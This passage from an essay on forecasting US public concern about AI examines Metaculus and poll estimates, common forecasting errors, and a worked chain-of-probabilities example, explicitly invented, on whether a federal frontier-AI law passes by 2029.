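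Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have learned from this. Their estimate for January 2028 fell from 19.3 per cent in August 2025 (Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025)) to 11.7 per cent by early July 2026 (Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*), though dislike of AI had not faded. Reaching even the lower figure would require a roughly twelvefold rise from the autumn.

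Another error is to assume that the trend in a few recent polls will continue at the same rate. The share of people choosing AI in Navigator's poll rose by five points a month to reach 21 per cent in October. If that rate continued, every American would choose it by February 2028. Attention usually jumps after an event and then falls, as it did for immigration early in 2026. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how likely another shock is and how long its effect will last. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll by The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

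Forecasters also forget that other issues compete for attention. Metaculus users noted that only 9 per cent of Gallup's respondents named inflation and 14 per cent named immigration, even though they could name more than one problem. At 11.7 per cent, AI would have ranked above inflation. AI's rank in 2028 will depend partly on wars, prices and scandals that nobody can foresee. In April 2025, few people would have expected a war with Iran to be among the main issues of the 2026 midterms. Daponte-Smith avoided this error by predicting that AI would worsen existing worries.

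Most of these authors also benefit if politicians believe them. A campaigner who predicts a backlash gives legislators a reason to act before it comes, as latent opinion does in V. O. Key's account. If they act early enough, the backlash may never happen, and the forecast will look wrong even though it prompted them to act. Users of forecasting platforms have less reason to exaggerate, since they lose points or money when they are wrong, but a market with few traders can reflect the guesses of a handful of people.

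### One forecast as a chain of probabilities

Adding detail to a forecast makes it easier to check but less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland gave this trade-off as a reason a detailed scenario can be worth writing even if it is unlikely. The same trade-off applies to any forecast that requires several events to happen in sequence.

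McGuire's essay predicts that AI will disrupt people's lives, voters will put pressure on politicians, and Washington will abandon its light approach to regulation. Suppose he meant that this pressure would produce a binding federal law on frontier models by 20 January 2029. The percentages below are invented to show the method. Each is the chance of a step if all the earlier steps have happened, and the running total is the product of the percentages so far.

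| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI disrupts many people's lives by 2028 | 90% | 90% |
| At least 10 per cent of Americans name AI in Gallup's open question | 60% | 54% |
| A House majority and 60 senators pass a bill | 60% | 32% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 60% | 19% |
| The law binds frontier developers more tightly than state laws already did | 75% | 15% |

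Each step in the forecast is more likely than not, but the whole forecast has only about a 15 per cent chance of coming true. A reader who finds each step plausible can easily think the conclusion is plausible too.

The 60 per cent for the president's signature or an override assumes that a tenth of the country names AI as a top problem and that 60 senators have already voted for a bill, so it is much higher than Trump's statements about AI rules might suggest. Using today's chance of a signature would count the lack of public pressure twice, in the second step and again in the fourth. If the right figure were 30 per cent even under those conditions, the total would fall to about 7 per cent. Raising the first step from 90 per cent to certainty would add less than 2 points, so the president's decision deserves more of a forecaster's attention than the pace of AI progress.

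A law could also pass without these voters, perhaps because developers wanted to avoid state rules or another surprise export order. If there were a 10 per cent chance of this whenever the chain failed, the total chance of a strict law would be about 23 per cent. More than a third of that chance would come from laws that voters had not forced, so a law passed in 2028 would not by itself prove the backlash forecasters right.
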